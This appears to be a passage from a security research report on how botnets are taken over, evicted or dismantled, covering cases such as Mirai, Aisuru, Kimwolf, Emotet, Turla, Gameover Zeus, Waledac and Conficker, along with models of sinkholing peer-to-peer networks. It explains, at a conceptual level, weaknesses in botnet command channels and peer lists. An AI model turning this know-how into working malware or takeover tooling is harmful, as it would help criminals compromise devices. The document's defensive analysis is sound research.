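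In *Worm War*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Hilt, Mercês and colleagues found code that removes rival malware in Mirai, Kaiten and Qbot (unrelated to Qakbot), the three malware families that criminals most often used to build botnets from routers and similar devices. Mirai's original code, which its author put online in 2016, stopped any program whose name matched that of a rival called Anime. Because the code is public and the list of targets is easy to edit, new users can add their own competitors, including other people's versions of Mirai. Some versions also protect three of a router's network ports, the numbered entry points for connections, against further infection.

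Cryptocurrency miners use a computer's processor to earn digital coins. Two miners on one machine must share its processor, so their operators have a particularly good reason to remove competitors. Trend Micro's *War of Linux Cryptocurrency Miners* describes samples that stop competing miners, delete their traces and prevent them from running again. They also search for miners inside containers, the sealed packages in which many companies run their server software. Some also stop legitimate programs that use a lot of processing power. The earnings that Trend Micro could check were small, with three digital wallets extracted from the samples having received about $777 in total by 3 September 2020.

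Hilt and colleagues found no technical reason why several kinds of botnet malware could not run on one router, but operators do not want to share the connection. McMillan (2025), in *The FBI Destroyed an Internet Weapon, but Criminals Picked Up the Pieces*, wrote instead that such devices can often join only one botnet at a time. Both may be right in practice, because a device that could run several bots will still end up with one if each new bot deletes the previous one.

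### What the security companies counted

Almost everything known about eviction comes from security companies, which mostly learn about it by taking malware samples apart. The largest number in the Trend Micro study comes from this kind of analysis. Momentum, a botnet malware that the company described in December 2019, carried a list of 438 program names to stop. The list represents fewer than 438 rivals, since one malware family can run under several names, and it doesn't show which of them Momentum found on the machines it infected.

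A sample shows that malware can remove its rivals. How often this matters depends on how many of the machines a newcomer reaches are already infected, and on whether its list of malware to remove includes what is there. If the earlier malware has closed the way in, the newcomer never gets inside to use its list. Neither Trend Micro study gives a success rate.

Hilt and colleagues reported that Trend Micro's software recorded 9.2 million attempts to guess router passwords in January 2019 and 249 million that December, a 27-fold increase, before the number fell to 194 million in March 2020. In the busiest week, nearly 16,000 devices tried to log in to others over Telnet, an old and unencrypted way to control a device remotely. The company took that as a rough count of infected routers. Part of the increase in password guesses may have come from Trend Micro monitoring more routers, but that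 could hardly explain all of it. The figures measure attempts to break in, not how many routers passed from one botnet to another.

Advertisements are even weaker evidence. One seller on a criminal forum promised a version of Kaiten with a "pretty good botkiller", and complete packages with a private botnet, a password guesser and a bot killer could cost more than $150. Eviction code was clearly cheap and in demand, but the seller's claim is not reliable evidence of how well it worked.

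Criminals' efforts to protect their own bots provide better, though indirect, evidence. *The Most Powerful Ever?* (2025), by the Chinese security company XLab, examined Aisuru, a botnet of routers, cameras and video recorders that floods its targets with traffic. Rival malware recognises bots partly by behaviour such as deleting their own program file after they start. Aisuru's bots keep the file and use the names of ordinary system programs. Its developer would have had little reason to write this disguise if rivals seldom removed his bots.

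XLab also listed the messages that Aisuru's bots can send to their command server, including a report on the "killer". If "killer" means the part of the bot that removes rival malware, Aisuru's operators may know how often removal succeeds, which outsiders don't know.

### Hajime and BrickerBot

Some people have taken over devices supposedly to protect them. Researchers discovered the Hajime malware in October 2016. It guessed default passwords on the same kinds of devices as Mirai, then closed several of the ports through which Mirai and similar malware got in. It displayed a message in which its author claimed to be a "white hat" (a hacker with good intentions) securing systems. Researchers found no code in it for attacking anyone. Estimates of its size ranged from tens of thousands of devices to about 300,000.

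Device owners had only the word of Hajime's author about his intentions. The bots passed files to one another and could install new modules, so he could have added an attack module at any time. The bots accepted only messages signed with his key, which made it hard for anyone else to add one. Hajime's protection was also temporary, because restarting a device erased Hajime and reopened the ports, just as restarting a router in the KV botnet erased the FBI's fix.

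BrickerBot made devices useless to everyone. The security company Radware reported in April 2017 that the malware broke into poorly secured devices, overwrote their storage and cut their internet connections. Its author, who called himself the Janitor, claimed later that year to have disabled more than ten million devices. Nobody could confirm the number, which he had reason to exaggerate.

BrickerBot's method destroyed the owners' devices, but it kept rival malware out permanently. A device that has only been cleaned can be infected again the same day, which became a serious problem for the police in 2025.

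### What happened to RapperBot's devices

RapperBot was a botnet that customers could hire to knock websites offline. It consisted of roughly 65,000 to 95,000 devices, mostly video recorders and routers, according to *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, 2025). On 6 August 2025, investigators searched the alleged administrator's Oregon home. They ended the botnet's ability to attack and transferred administrative control of it to the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, part of the Pentagon. Two weeks later, prosecutors said that companies working with them had reported no RapperBot attacks since the takeover.

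The devices were soon attacking again as part of other botnets. Damian Menscher, an engineer at Google, told McMillan that criminals had raced to take over the freed machines and that Aisuru's operators got more than a quarter of them. Roland Dobbins of the network company Netscout similarly told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the remaining botnets had "pieced out" RapperBot's devices. He said that even if someone cleaned and restarted a device, other malware would generally infect it again within minutes.

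Aisuru had been fighting RapperBot for these devices before the seizure. XLab described intense competition over one type of device in particular, and Aisuru's operators publicly taunted their rivals when they captured one. RapperBot presumably kept its devices partly by removing competing malware or keeping it out, which it could no longer do once its software stopped running.

Investigators controlled the botnet's administration and had identified its alleged operator, which is the position every captor in the earlier cases wanted. This did not protect the devices, because Aisuru's operators could get in through the devices' own weaknesses. A captor who wants to keep a botnet must therefore also secure its machines, or at least keep a program on them that removes intruders. It is unclear from the announcement whether investigators sent the bots any orders, and therefore whether they ever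 tried to keep rivals out.

McMillan linked the freed devices to Aisuru's record-breaking attacks that September, and Menscher said the attacks began immediately. But a quarter of RapperBot would be only about 16,000 to 24,000 devices. According to XLab, a leaked picture of Aisuru's control panel had already shown more than 300,000 bots in the spring, so the devices from RapperBot would have added between 5 and 8 percent. They may have mattered more than their share suggests if they had unusually fast connections, but Aisuru would have been very large without them. Menscher's estimate is the only published figure, and McMillan did not explain how Google arrived at it.

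### A manufacturer's update server

Aisuru had grown much faster a few months earlier by a different method. An anonymous source told XLab that in April 2025 one of the botnet's operators broke into a server that Totolink, a maker of cheap routers, used to distribute software updates. He changed the server's settings so that routers checking for an update would download and run a malicious script. The botnet soon passed 100,000 devices, and its operators had to work overtime to set up enough servers for them.

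The operator had captured an update channel, as the police did with Emotet, but this one belonged to a legitimate company. Because the routers were designed to take updates from it, he did not have to break into each one. This intrusion probably brought Aisuru more machines than the later competition for RapperBot's devices, even though those devices had lost their operator.

XLab could not verify who its source was, and he said he wanted the botnet dismantled, so he had a reason to make it sound dangerous. But some of his account matched the company's own data. The internet address from which the script was downloading malware was new on 25 April, and within a month it ranked among the 700,000 most popular in the world. An obscure address would be unlikely to rank that high unless a great many devices were contacting it. Totolink has since closed the hole, which took away a way for Aisuru's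 operators to recruit new routers, but they kept the ones they had, so the botnet did not shrink.

### Kimwolf and the police action of 2026

In October 2025 Aisuru's bots helped start a second botnet, Kimwolf, based on a variant of the same malware. Most home devices sit behind a router that blocks unexpected connections from the internet. Kimwolf's operators reached such devices from inside the home network by using residential proxy networks, services that send their customers' traffic through other people's home connections. CyberScoop reported that Kimwolf had taken over more than two million Android TV devices by January 2026.

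On 2 January the security company Synthient disclosed the weakness Kimwolf was exploiting. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Feds Disrupt IoT Botnets Behind Huge DDoS Attacks* (2026), the disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but several new botnets copied its method and competed for the same devices. One of them, JackSkid, also searched for devices inside home networks.

On 19 March 2026 authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and a smaller botnet called Mossad. The US part of the operation seized internet domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure. The published sizes of these botnets and of RapperBot cover different things:

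| Botnet | Devices | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| RapperBot | 65,000 to 95,000 | Used regularly in attacks, according to the 2025 complaint |
| Aisuru | About 300,000 | Bots reported in 2025, partly from a leaked control panel |
| Kimwolf | More than 2 million | Android TV devices taken over by January 2026 |
| Kimwolf | Over 1 million | Infected worldwide, according to the US announcement of May 2026 |
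| All four botnets of 2026 | Over 3 million | Infected worldwide as of March 2026 |

The two figures for Kimwolf don't necessarily conflict, since two million is "over a million", but prosecutors seem to have chosen a more cautious number. The total of three million may also include some devices more than once, because the four botnets were competing for the same ones.

In *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Alaska, said the operation was meant to interrupt the botnets' communications and prevent further infections and attacks. It did not mention sending the bots orders or removing the malware. In the terms used for the earlier cases, this was a takedown, and it left the devices about as easy to infect as before. Shutting down all the main competitors at once avoided the mistake of August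 2025, when Aisuru was left free to take over the devices RapperBot lost, but a new group could still use the same weaknesses. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the three million devices have since joined another botnet.

A botnet's operators may be harder to replace than its servers. In May 2026 Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa whom US prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf, as KrebsOnSecurity's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026) reported. Alaska Native News' *Canadian man arrested by international authorities, charged with administrating KimWolf DDoS botnet* (2026), a reprint of the official announcement, adds that authorities seized the online services behind 45 platforms that sold attacks to order, at least one of which had worked with Kimwolf. Taking away a botnet's customers makes it less profitable no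 matter who runs it, which seizing one group's servers does not do.

### The intruder in Emotet's delivery system

An unknown person broke into part of the Emotet botnet's infrastructure in July 2020, six months before the police took the botnet over. Emotet had just resumed sending spam after a five-month break. Its operators stored their malware on hacked websites, and victims who opened an infected document or clicked on a link downloaded it from there. On 21 July the intruder began replacing the malware on these sites with harmless animated images, including one of the actor James Franco.

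The operators had made this easy by using the same password for every web shell, the publicly available script that let them manage the hacked sites remotely. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont had pointed this out the previous December. In Threatpost's *A Cyber ‘Vigilante’ is Sabotaging Emotet’s Return* (2020), Sherrod DeGrippo of the security company Proofpoint gave a slightly different explanation, saying that the sites themselves still had default usernames and passwords.

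SecurityWeek's *Hacker Replaced Emotet Payloads With GIF Images* reports that the intruder was soon replacing about a quarter of the files. At first this happened within an hour of Emotet's operators posting them, and a day later within 20 minutes, which suggests an automated attack. The operators sent out less malware for a while, apparently to keep the images from spreading, but the images reappeared on some sites when the operators resumed. Eventually the operators regained control and went back to sending spam.

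The intruder had captured a channel for delivering new infections. Computers already infected with Emotet received commands through its relays, and there is no sign that he could reach the relays. He therefore had much less control than the police did six months later, when they could change the software on existing bots.

Beaumont worried that somebody else could use the same weakness to deliver malware that was harder to detect. SearchSecurity's *Emotet botnet hacked, malware replaced with humorous GIFs* quotes his warning that Emotet sent a great many emails. A rival who replaced the files would have used Emotet's spam campaign to add each new victim to his own botnet. Nobody knows whether anyone did this quietly. The GIFs attracted attention because people could see them, but a victim who got different malware would hardly have noticed.

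### Spies who used other people's bots

Turla, a Russian hacking group, used the tools of a group of Iranian spies. NSA's *Turla Group Exploits Iranian APT To Expand Coverage Of Victims* (2019), a joint warning with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, concerns two Iranian spying programs, Neuron and Nautilus. On some victims' systems, someone using an address connected with the Iranians had installed one of these programs, and Turla's servers later contacted the same copy. To do that, Turla must have had the right cryptographic keys, and it probably also had the software for sending commands.

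This meets the definition of capture better than almost any case among criminals. The Iranian programs were still running on the victims' machines, and they responded to a second operator, Turla, which had the keys. The Iranians had not abandoned them. According to Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure in Widespread Attacks*, the British agency said the Iranians were "almost certainly not aware" of what Turla was doing.

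Not all of Turla's other uses of the Iranians' work were captures. In 2017 and 2018 it tested the Iranian tools Neuron and Nautilus on victims it had already hacked with its own malware, which only required a copy of the programs. Later it searched for the Iranians' victims by checking more than 3,500 internet addresses in at least 35 countries for a particular web shell, and tried to get in where it found one, according to Threatpost's *Turla Compromises, Infiltrates Iranian APT Infrastructure*. Reuters' *Hacking the hackers* (2019) reported that Turla had also got into the Iranians' command systems and used them to distribute its own malicious code.

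The number of addresses scanned therefore does not show how many bots Turla captured, and the agencies did not give a count. Most of the evidence behind their warning is also secret. Some outside support comes from the security company Symantec, which had reported in June 2019 that Turla used the Iranian group's infrastructure to attack an organisation in the Middle East.

In January 2022, a group that the security company Mandiant suspects was Turla took over part of Andromeda, a much older botnet that criminals had used for profit. Andromeda was still spreading on USB drives, but the registrations of some of its command domains had expired. The hackers re-registered at least three of these domains, and Andromeda's bots began reporting to them. Sekoia had the same opportunity with PlugX, but these hackers intended to use the machines.

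The hackers used very few of the infected computers. The bots sent basic information about each computer, which let the hackers choose which ones to use. On those, they first installed a program that explored the computer and, in September 2022, another that could steal data. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Mandiant saw Andromeda infections in many industries but found the suspected Turla programs only in Ukraine. Security staff would also be less likely to closely investigate an old, familiar infection. SecurityWeek quotes Mandiant's warning that other groups could use lapsed domains in the same way to deliver new malware.

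The link to Turla is an inference. MITRE ATT&CK's *C0026* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking campaigns, says only that several tools and tactics were consistent with the group's past operations. The evidence for the capture doesn't depend on that link, because whoever registered the domains could send new programs to computers that somebody else had infected.

### Three controllers of the Moobot routers

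Criminals installed malware called Moobot on Ubiquiti routers that still had the default administrator password. Hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, then took over the routers, using Moobot to install their own scripts and files, and turned the botnet into a spying tool. The US Justice Department announced in February 2024 that the FBI had taken control of several hundred of these routers and cleared them the month before, under a court order.

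The FBI used Moobot too. It had the malware copy and delete the stolen data and malicious files, and then changed the firewall settings to block remote access until the owners could secure their routers. Owners could reverse the change. Because somebody else had already installed Moobot, neither the GRU nor the FBI had to install its own malware on each router.

It is less certain that the GRU took the botnet from anyone. The announcement did not explain how the GRU's hackers came to control Moobot, and the criminals could have sold or lent them access. Turla's use of the Iranian programs is stronger evidence of capture in that respect, because the British agency specifically ruled out the owners' cooperation. The FBI's operation is easier to interpret, since neither the criminals nor the GRU can have agreed to it.

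### Why criminals delete what spies reuse

Criminals have little reason to capture a rival's bots when they can delete them. Anyone who can delete a bot has already broken into the machine, so they can install software they know and control. Adding a rival to a list of programs to delete is also much less work than capturing its bots, which would require understanding a different control channel for each rival and perhaps stealing a key. A captured bot might still have a second way to contact its old operator, as Torpig did through Mebroot.

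A captured bot is more useful to spies because it leads them to victims someone else has already found, and an investigator who discovers it will probably blame the original operator. Unlike a teenager who rents a botnet for $5, an intelligence service may also have the time and skill to break into another group's command servers.

The fact that criminals rarely capture other malware is therefore poor evidence that capture is difficult. They had an easier way to get what they wanted, and nobody knows how many would have succeeded if they had tried. Captures are also harder to notice than evictions. Analysts can find eviction code by taking a sample apart, whereas Symantec had reported only one attack in which Turla used the Iranians' tools before the two intelligence agencies revealed others. The true number of captures is probably higher than the published number, but it would have to be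 far higher to match the number of evictions.

The hundreds of thousands of devices that have passed between router botnets don't count as captured agents. When Aisuru's operators took over a video recorder from RapperBot, their malware replaced the RapperBot program instead of taking control of it. The recorder's weak security would have let Aisuru in whatever had been running there before, so better command authentication in RapperBot would not have prevented the takeover. A secure recorder would have prevented it, but RapperBot could not have infected a secure recorder either.

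## Network models and laboratory takeovers

Many criminals moved to peer-to-peer botnets because defenders kept finding and blocking their central servers. In *Highly resilient peer-to-peer botnets are here*, Andriesse, Rossow and colleagues report that this was apparently why someone rewrote the Zeus banking malware in 2011 so that its bots passed orders to one another. Seizing a single server no longer worked, but the bots could still be captured. Outsiders cut off part of the ZeroAccess botnet from its operators in 2013, and nearly all of Gameover Zeus in 2014, by changing the bots' records of one another. Both botnets signed their commands, so the captors could hold the bots but not give them new orders.

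### Bots as points on a graph

Rossow and colleagues modelled a peer-to-peer botnet as a directed graph, in which each bot is a point with an arrow to every bot on its peer list. A bot's popularity is the number of arrows pointing to it, and popular bots have more influence on how information spreads.

Routable bots, in the model's terms, can accept incoming connections. Others sit behind a home router or firewall and can only start connections themselves. In the botnets the team measured, these non-routable bots made up 60 to 87 percent of the bots it listed. A captor can't contact them first, so he has to get onto their peer lists through the routable bots and then wait for the non-routable bots to connect to him.

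Every attack in the model adds, deletes or replaces arrows. To insert a false peer, a captor must add an arrow that leads to it, because a peer that no bot lists has no effect on the network. He can ruin a bot's list by deleting its entries or replacing them with dead addresses. He has partitioned the botnet if he does this until no information can pass between two groups of bots, and sinkholed it if he replaces the entries with the addresses of his own machines.

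Rossow and colleagues generally preferred sinkholing to partitioning. A partition can seldom be reversed, and afterwards neither the operator nor the captor can reach the bots. A sinkhole keeps the captor in contact with the bots and records which machines are infected. But far more bots contact a sinkhole than contact an ordinary bot, so the operator can easily spot it and attack it, much as Raptor Train's operators later attacked the FBI's servers.

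A captor also needs to know how much of the network he has reached. He can crawl it, asking each bot for its peers and then asking those peers for theirs, or he can insert a false peer and count the bots that contact it. In one of the two networks of Sality, a botnet that installed other malware, a day of crawling in November 2012 found 22,351 internet addresses. The false peer was contacted from 912,090, about 41 times as many. Bots that change addresses inflate a daily count, but not nearly enough to explain this difference. The crawler missed most of the bots because Sality's peer lists contained only routable ones, which other machines can contact directly. Someone who relied on crawling could therefore have greatly overestimated how much of the network he had reached.

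### Which networks could be sinkholed

The team built prototype attacks and tested them on the four peer-to-peer families still active in late 2012:

| Family | How a bot chose its peers | Main obstacle for a captor | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | Preferred the most recently seen, and let a stranger replace the whole list | Frequent changes of encryption and protocol | Relatively easy to sinkhole |
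| ZeroAccess | Kept the 256 most recent | Genuine announcements overwrote false entries within seconds | Feasible, starting with the routable bots |
| Gameover Zeus | Added strangers while it knew fewer than 50 peers, and took up to ten entries per reply | Blocked addresses that sent too many requests, and had backup domain names | Difficult |
| Sality | Kept and recommended peers with a good record | Bots behind routers would not drop reputable peers | Very difficult |

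Kelihos and ZeroAccess preferred recent entries, which is sensible in a network where machines constantly appear and disappear, but a captor can always supply an entry that looks newer than the real ones. Sality scored its peers on whether they answered correctly. The team's false peers earned high scores by following the protocol, and the bots then recommended them to others. A captor must also remove the genuine peers, which the team found a way to do on routable bots but not on the others.

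Gameover Zeus was hard to take over mainly because its bots had a backup way to get a peer list. If a bot got no update for seven days, it tried a set of fixed addresses and then the generated domain names, where it could download a new peer list. Someone who controlled every peer list but not the domain names would therefore have lost the bots again after about a week.

A weak botnet can last for years if nobody attacks it or if its operators are willing to start again, so a long life does not necessarily indicate a strong design. ZeroAccess was one of the longest-surviving families even though it was fairly easy to sinkhole. Researchers sinkholed the first version of Kelihos in September 2011 and the second in March 2012, and the operators replaced each with another built on much the same protocol. As late as April 2017, a US court ordered the government to set up substitute servers against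 Kelihos (*U.S. v. Levashov*, 2017).

The assessments come from prototypes, and Rossow and colleagues did not try to take over all four botnets. They were especially careful with partitioning and tested it on only one bot at a time. Routable bots recovered quickly because other bots still listed them and contacted them. A bot behind a router could stay isolated forever unless it had a backup channel.

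### How much protection a longer list gives

Suppose a bot keeps a list of *n* peers and picks each one from a pool of candidates, of which a fraction *f* are false. One genuine peer is enough to keep the bot in touch with its operator, so the captor succeeds only if all *n* are false. If the picks are independent, meaning that one false entry makes the next no more likely to be false, the probability is *f* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *fⁿ*:

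| False candidates | List of 10 | List of 50 | List of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

Under these assumptions, a long peer list protects a bot very well. To have an even chance of isolating a bot with 500 peers, the captor would have to make about 99.86 percent of the candidate peers false.

The rule for refreshing the list can matter even more. If a bot draws a completely new list of ten peers each day from a pool that is 90 percent false, it will be isolated on about 35 percent of days, but the chance that it stays isolated for a whole week is only 0.06 percent. If the bot instead has to ask its current peers for new candidates, it can never escape once all ten are false, because they will recommend only more false peers. If the pool stays 90 percent false until then, the chance that the bot is trapped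 within seven draws is 95 percent, compared with under 4 percent for a list of 50.

A bot that replaces a peer only when that peer stops answering is harder to trap, because the captor has to wait for the bot's genuine peers to disappear. If each of ten genuine peers independently has a 50% chance of disappearing in a given month, the chance that all ten disappear that month is about one in a thousand.

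In practice, entries are usually not independent, which mostly helps the captor. Bots receive entries in batches, and a false peer fills the whole batch with false entries. If a bot copies its entire list from one randomly chosen peer, and 90 percent of peers are false, it has a 90 percent chance of being isolated whether the list holds ten entries or 500. Bots that accept false entries also pass them on, so the fraction *f* rises during the attack. Sality limited the damage by letting a stranger overwrite only one entry per internet address, so a captor needed many addresses.

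### Three thousand Waledac bots in a laboratory

Waledac, a spam botnet that appeared in late 2008, had peer lists of up to 500 entries, but one oversized message from an unknown sender could replace every entry. In *The case for in-the-lab botnet experimentation* (2010), Calvet, Davis and colleagues used this weakness in a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many peers. Waledac's bots told peers apart by an identity number instead of an internet address, so a single machine could pose as hundreds of peers.

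The team ran the real malware on a cluster of 98 servers with no internet connection, each hosting about 30 virtual computers. The botnet had 2,300 ordinary bots, which sent spam, and 500 relays, which passed them orders. The researchers wrote their own command server after studying how the original one behaved. Eight addresses stood in for the servers between the relays and the command server, bringing the total to 2,809 nodes.

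The attack used five more virtual computers. Three posed as relays, one sent false peer lists every minute to a chosen group of 25, 100 or 200 real relays, and the last ran a false command server. A Waledac bot that failed ten times in a row to reach a relay would download a clean list from a website, so the false relays had to keep answering. The attack therefore needed the false server, which gave the bots jobs that resulted in no spam. The bots accepted these jobs because Waledac did not sign its commands, so this was a capture in the full sense.

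Before the attack, the botnet sent about 13,200 emails a minute. The team almost completely stopped the spam within an hour of starting the attack. It repeated the attack three times for each group size and got similar results.

Attacking 25 relays, 5 percent of the total, eventually worked as well as attacking 200, because the bots themselves spread the false entries to relays that the team had not targeted. The larger attacks caused more traffic than the false relays could handle, so the false relays dropped some messages, and bots that got no answer escaped through the backup website. An attacker who targets more bots than he can serve may therefore lose some that he has already captured.

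Spam dipped, briefly climbed above its normal level and then collapsed. Anyone judging the attack by its early effect on spam would have thought it was failing. The researchers attributed the rise to the real command server having been overloaded, so that each bot they captured left it more time to serve the remaining bots, which together sent more spam than the whole botnet normally did.

Waledac's operators had used the same encryption key for every bot for about ten months. When the team ran its own command server, creating a separate key for each bot overloaded it, so the operators' apparent mistake may have been deliberate. Calvet and colleagues suspected that the workload also explained why Waledac did not sign its commands. This explanation is less convincing, because a server can sign a command once and send it to any number of bots.

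The experiment left out the human operator, who might have noticed the attack and sent the bots an update. The team suggested that researchers could play this role in later tests. The simulated internet was also simple, and its computers did not go on and off or have their malware removed, as real ones do. Every bot started with a list of all 500 relays, whereas a real Waledac bot knew only a small part of the network. The hour it took to stop the spam is therefore a poor guide to how long the same attack would have taken outside the laboratory.

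In *Walowdac*, Stock, Göbel and colleagues describe how they infiltrated the live botnet with a program that imitated a Waledac bot. Rossow and colleagues later credited them with the first successful attack on a loosely organised peer-to-peer botnet. This field work is some evidence for the laboratory team's conclusion that strangers could get into the network, but only the laboratory team could repeat the attack and compare different versions of it.

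### What command authentication leaves open

Signed commands would have stopped Calvet's team from giving the bots new tasks. They would also have stopped Torpig's bots from accepting an outsider's configuration file. Storm, Waledac's predecessor, needed the same protection, since researchers showed in 2008 that anyone could make its bots run any program.

But a bot can check the signature only on messages it receives. If a captor surrounds it with peers that pass on nothing, the bot receives no orders and keeps requesting them.

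Signatures can't easily protect the peer lists either, because any bot must be able to tell another which peers it knows. Waledac did sign one list, which gave the addresses of the servers above the relays. Calvet and colleagues couldn't forge this list, so they had to give their laboratory server the real servers' addresses. The signature didn't affect the attack, because the false relays never passed messages up to those servers.

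Nugache, Gameover Zeus and the first version of ZeroAccess all signed their commands but included nothing to show that a command had already been used, so their bots would obey a replayed one. A captor who can only replay the operator's past commands has much less power than one who can forge new ones. Numbering the commands would prevent replay, although TrickBot's operators found that a numbering rule could lock them out of their own bots.

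Signatures also fail to protect a botnet once an outsider has the key, as the FBI apparently did with Qakbot. Gameover Zeus had a similar weakness. Its operators controlled the peer network using a private key and a program on their own machines, according to *Gameover Zeus* (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015), a set of slides about the takeover. Anyone who obtained that key could have given orders to every bot they could reach.

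Removing a botnet's central command server still leaves a signing key to steal, since one party must hold that key if the bots are to obey only that party. Even an operator who keeps the key offline has to use it to send each new order. Rossow and colleagues noted in 2013 that police might seize the equipment an operator uses to create commands and then order the bots to clean up. If a server signs whatever an administrator enters, an intruder doesn't have to copy the key.

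### Gameover Zeus, all at once

The captors of Gameover Zeus had to block three channels at the same time, because the operators could have used an open channel to repair a blocked one. Peterson (2014), the FBI agent on the case, told a US court in *Declaration of Special Agent Elliott Peterson* that the operators could update nearly the whole botnet within 24 hours. They had done so many times after researchers sinkholed bots or published weaknesses. Peterson put the botnet at 500,000 to one million infected computers, of which about 250,000 were active at any time.

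The operation began on 30 May 2014, according to CrowdStrike, which took part. The team replaced the entries in the bots' peer lists with sinkholes, as in the graph model. This stopped the bots from passing updates to one another, but they could still send stolen data and receive commands through the botnet's thousands of relays.

Each bot kept a separate list of up to 20 relays. The team could add false relays to this list, but a bot would switch to one only if its current relay, or the server behind it, stopped responding. Sandee and colleagues reported that getting bots to switch required the help of internet providers.

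The captors dealt with the backup domain names last. These names used six endings, and registries in the United States ran five of them. Some of those registries helped voluntarily and others needed a court order. They directed the names to a server that gave each bot a new peer list chosen by the captors. A US court could not take over names under the sixth ending, Russia's .ru, so it ordered the largest American internet providers to block them.

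Blocking in the United States had no effect on the roughly three-quarters of infected computers that were elsewhere. If the 1,000 names were spread evenly over the six endings, operators who registered every .ru name could have expected to catch about one in six of the foreign bots' searches. This gap seems to have done little harm. By July all or nearly all active bots were communicating only with the substitute server, according to *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*.

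That result almost exactly matches the model's condition for a complete sinkhole, although the claim comes from the captors themselves. Rossow and colleagues had also predicted that the attack would require both false peer lists and the cooperation of several domain registries. But they were partly describing a plan that they went on to help carry out, so the prediction was not independent. Tillmann Werner, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, was one of the three people who presented the operation in 2015, and the slides thanked several of his co-authors.

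The relays also reveal a limit of the model, because a graph drawn only from peer lists can show a bot as isolated when it still has a working route to its operator. The team's earlier attempt failed for this reason.

Gameover's captors did not have the signing key, so they could not tell the bots to delete themselves. Unlike the police who took over Emotet, they did not control the bots' updates and had to leave the cleaning to others. By July the number of infected computers had fallen by 31 percent, and the Justice Department credited internet providers and victims with the cleanup.

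### ZeroAccess and the half that got away

Symantec's researchers were testing a plan to sinkhole ZeroAccess when its operators fixed the weakness it relied on. On 29 June 2013, a new version began to spread through the botnet's own peer network. According to slides published by Virus Bulletin, the bots no longer used one of the message types that had made them vulnerable, and they kept a second, internal list with room for about 16 million addresses. A captor could fill the short working list with false peers, but a bot now had a large reserve of other addresses to try.

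Symantec began sinkholing in mid-July, saying it risked losing its chance if it waited. According to the slides, the update went to one of the two networks that made up the current version of ZeroAccess, leaving about 900,000 possible targets. Symantec cut off more than half a million bots, from a botnet of 1.9 million on a typical day, according to SecurityWeek. That is over half of the bots that were still vulnerable and about a quarter of the whole botnet.

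Rossow and colleagues had judged that ZeroAccess could be sinkholed, and they were largely right about the network without the update. The operators changed the design of the other network before anyone could test the prediction there. Symantec thought the operators might have been reacting to a research report published that May, which discussed the weakness. Rossow's team had said it wrote up its results so that operators could not directly use them to strengthen their botnets. If a report did prompt the change, leaving out the details may not be enough to keep operators from fixing a weakness, since an operator who learns that his botnet has one can look for it himself.

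Symantec's attempt differed from the Gameover Zeus takeover mainly in timing. In both cases the operators could repair their bots through the peer network. Gameover's captors closed every channel before the operators could do so, whereas Symantec was still preparing when the update came. A laboratory test can show whether a weakness exists, but not how long the operator will leave it unfixed.

### Orders on a public blockchain

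Some botnets have replaced backup domain names with a record on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and no single company controls. The operator writes the command server's address there, and the bots read it. TrickBot's backup name on EmerDNS was an early version. In December 2025 XLab reported that the Android TV botnet Kimwolf had started finding its servers through the Ethereum Name Service, a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain, after opponents had repeatedly disabled its domains.

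Storing the server's address in a blockchain record protects the step at which bots look for a server. Only someone with the private key to the operator's blockchain account can change the record, so a captor can't use the Santa Barbara team's method against Torpig, which was to buy the next name in advance. There is also no registry that a court could order to redirect the name, as a court did in the Gameover operation.

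The ledger doesn't make the server itself any safer. Defenders can read it too, so they learn a new address as soon as the bots do and can ask the hosting company to disconnect the server. Old entries also stay visible, which gives investigators a history of the operator's servers. Most bots can't store a copy of the whole ledger and have to read it through a gateway, a service that looks up entries for them. The company that runs the gateway can refuse their queries, and a network owner may notice repeated Ethereum queries from a device such as a television.

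The operator also relies heavily on one key. Anyone who steals it can send every bot that reads the record to their own server. The operator can't ask a registrar to give the name back, and would need another channel to tell the bots to use a different account.

An abandoned botnet might be even easier to capture. The blockchain record would still point to the last server after the operator stopped paying for it, and the hosting company could rent the same address to someone else. If the bots didn't check who controlled the server, the new customer would have the same position that Sekoia gained with PlugX for $7, without interacting with the blockchain.

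## How many bots remain after a takeover

An abandoned botnet can last for years. Defenders cut the operators of the Conficker worm off from most of their bots in early 2009, but the number of infected machines kept rising until late 2010, and nearly a million remained in 2015. Whether that counts as success depends on the measure, because the operators could no longer control the bots or use them for crime, but the malware was still on the machines. Control, infection and crime can change at very different speeds after a takeover, and sometimes only one of them changes.

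### Conficker without its operators

Conficker appeared in November 2008. It spread between Windows computers through a flaw Microsoft had just fixed, and later also through USB drives and weak network passwords. From early 2009, the Conficker Working Group, a coalition of companies, registries and researchers, registered or blocked the domain names that Conficker's bots computed each day and directed the bots to sinkholes. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used the sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to measure how the botnet grew and shrank in 62 countries.

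In March 2009 the group made two small mistakes that let the operators reach some of the bots and install a new version that could also get updates from other bots. In April these bots installed a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and nearly a million people bought it. The operators later abandoned the botnet.

Like PlugX, the worm kept spreading without orders. In most countries the number of bots peaked around the end of 2010, and Asghari and colleagues think the worm had run out of vulnerable machines by then. Neither the arrests nor the last relevant security fix explains the decline, because it began before police arrested anyone and long after the fix.

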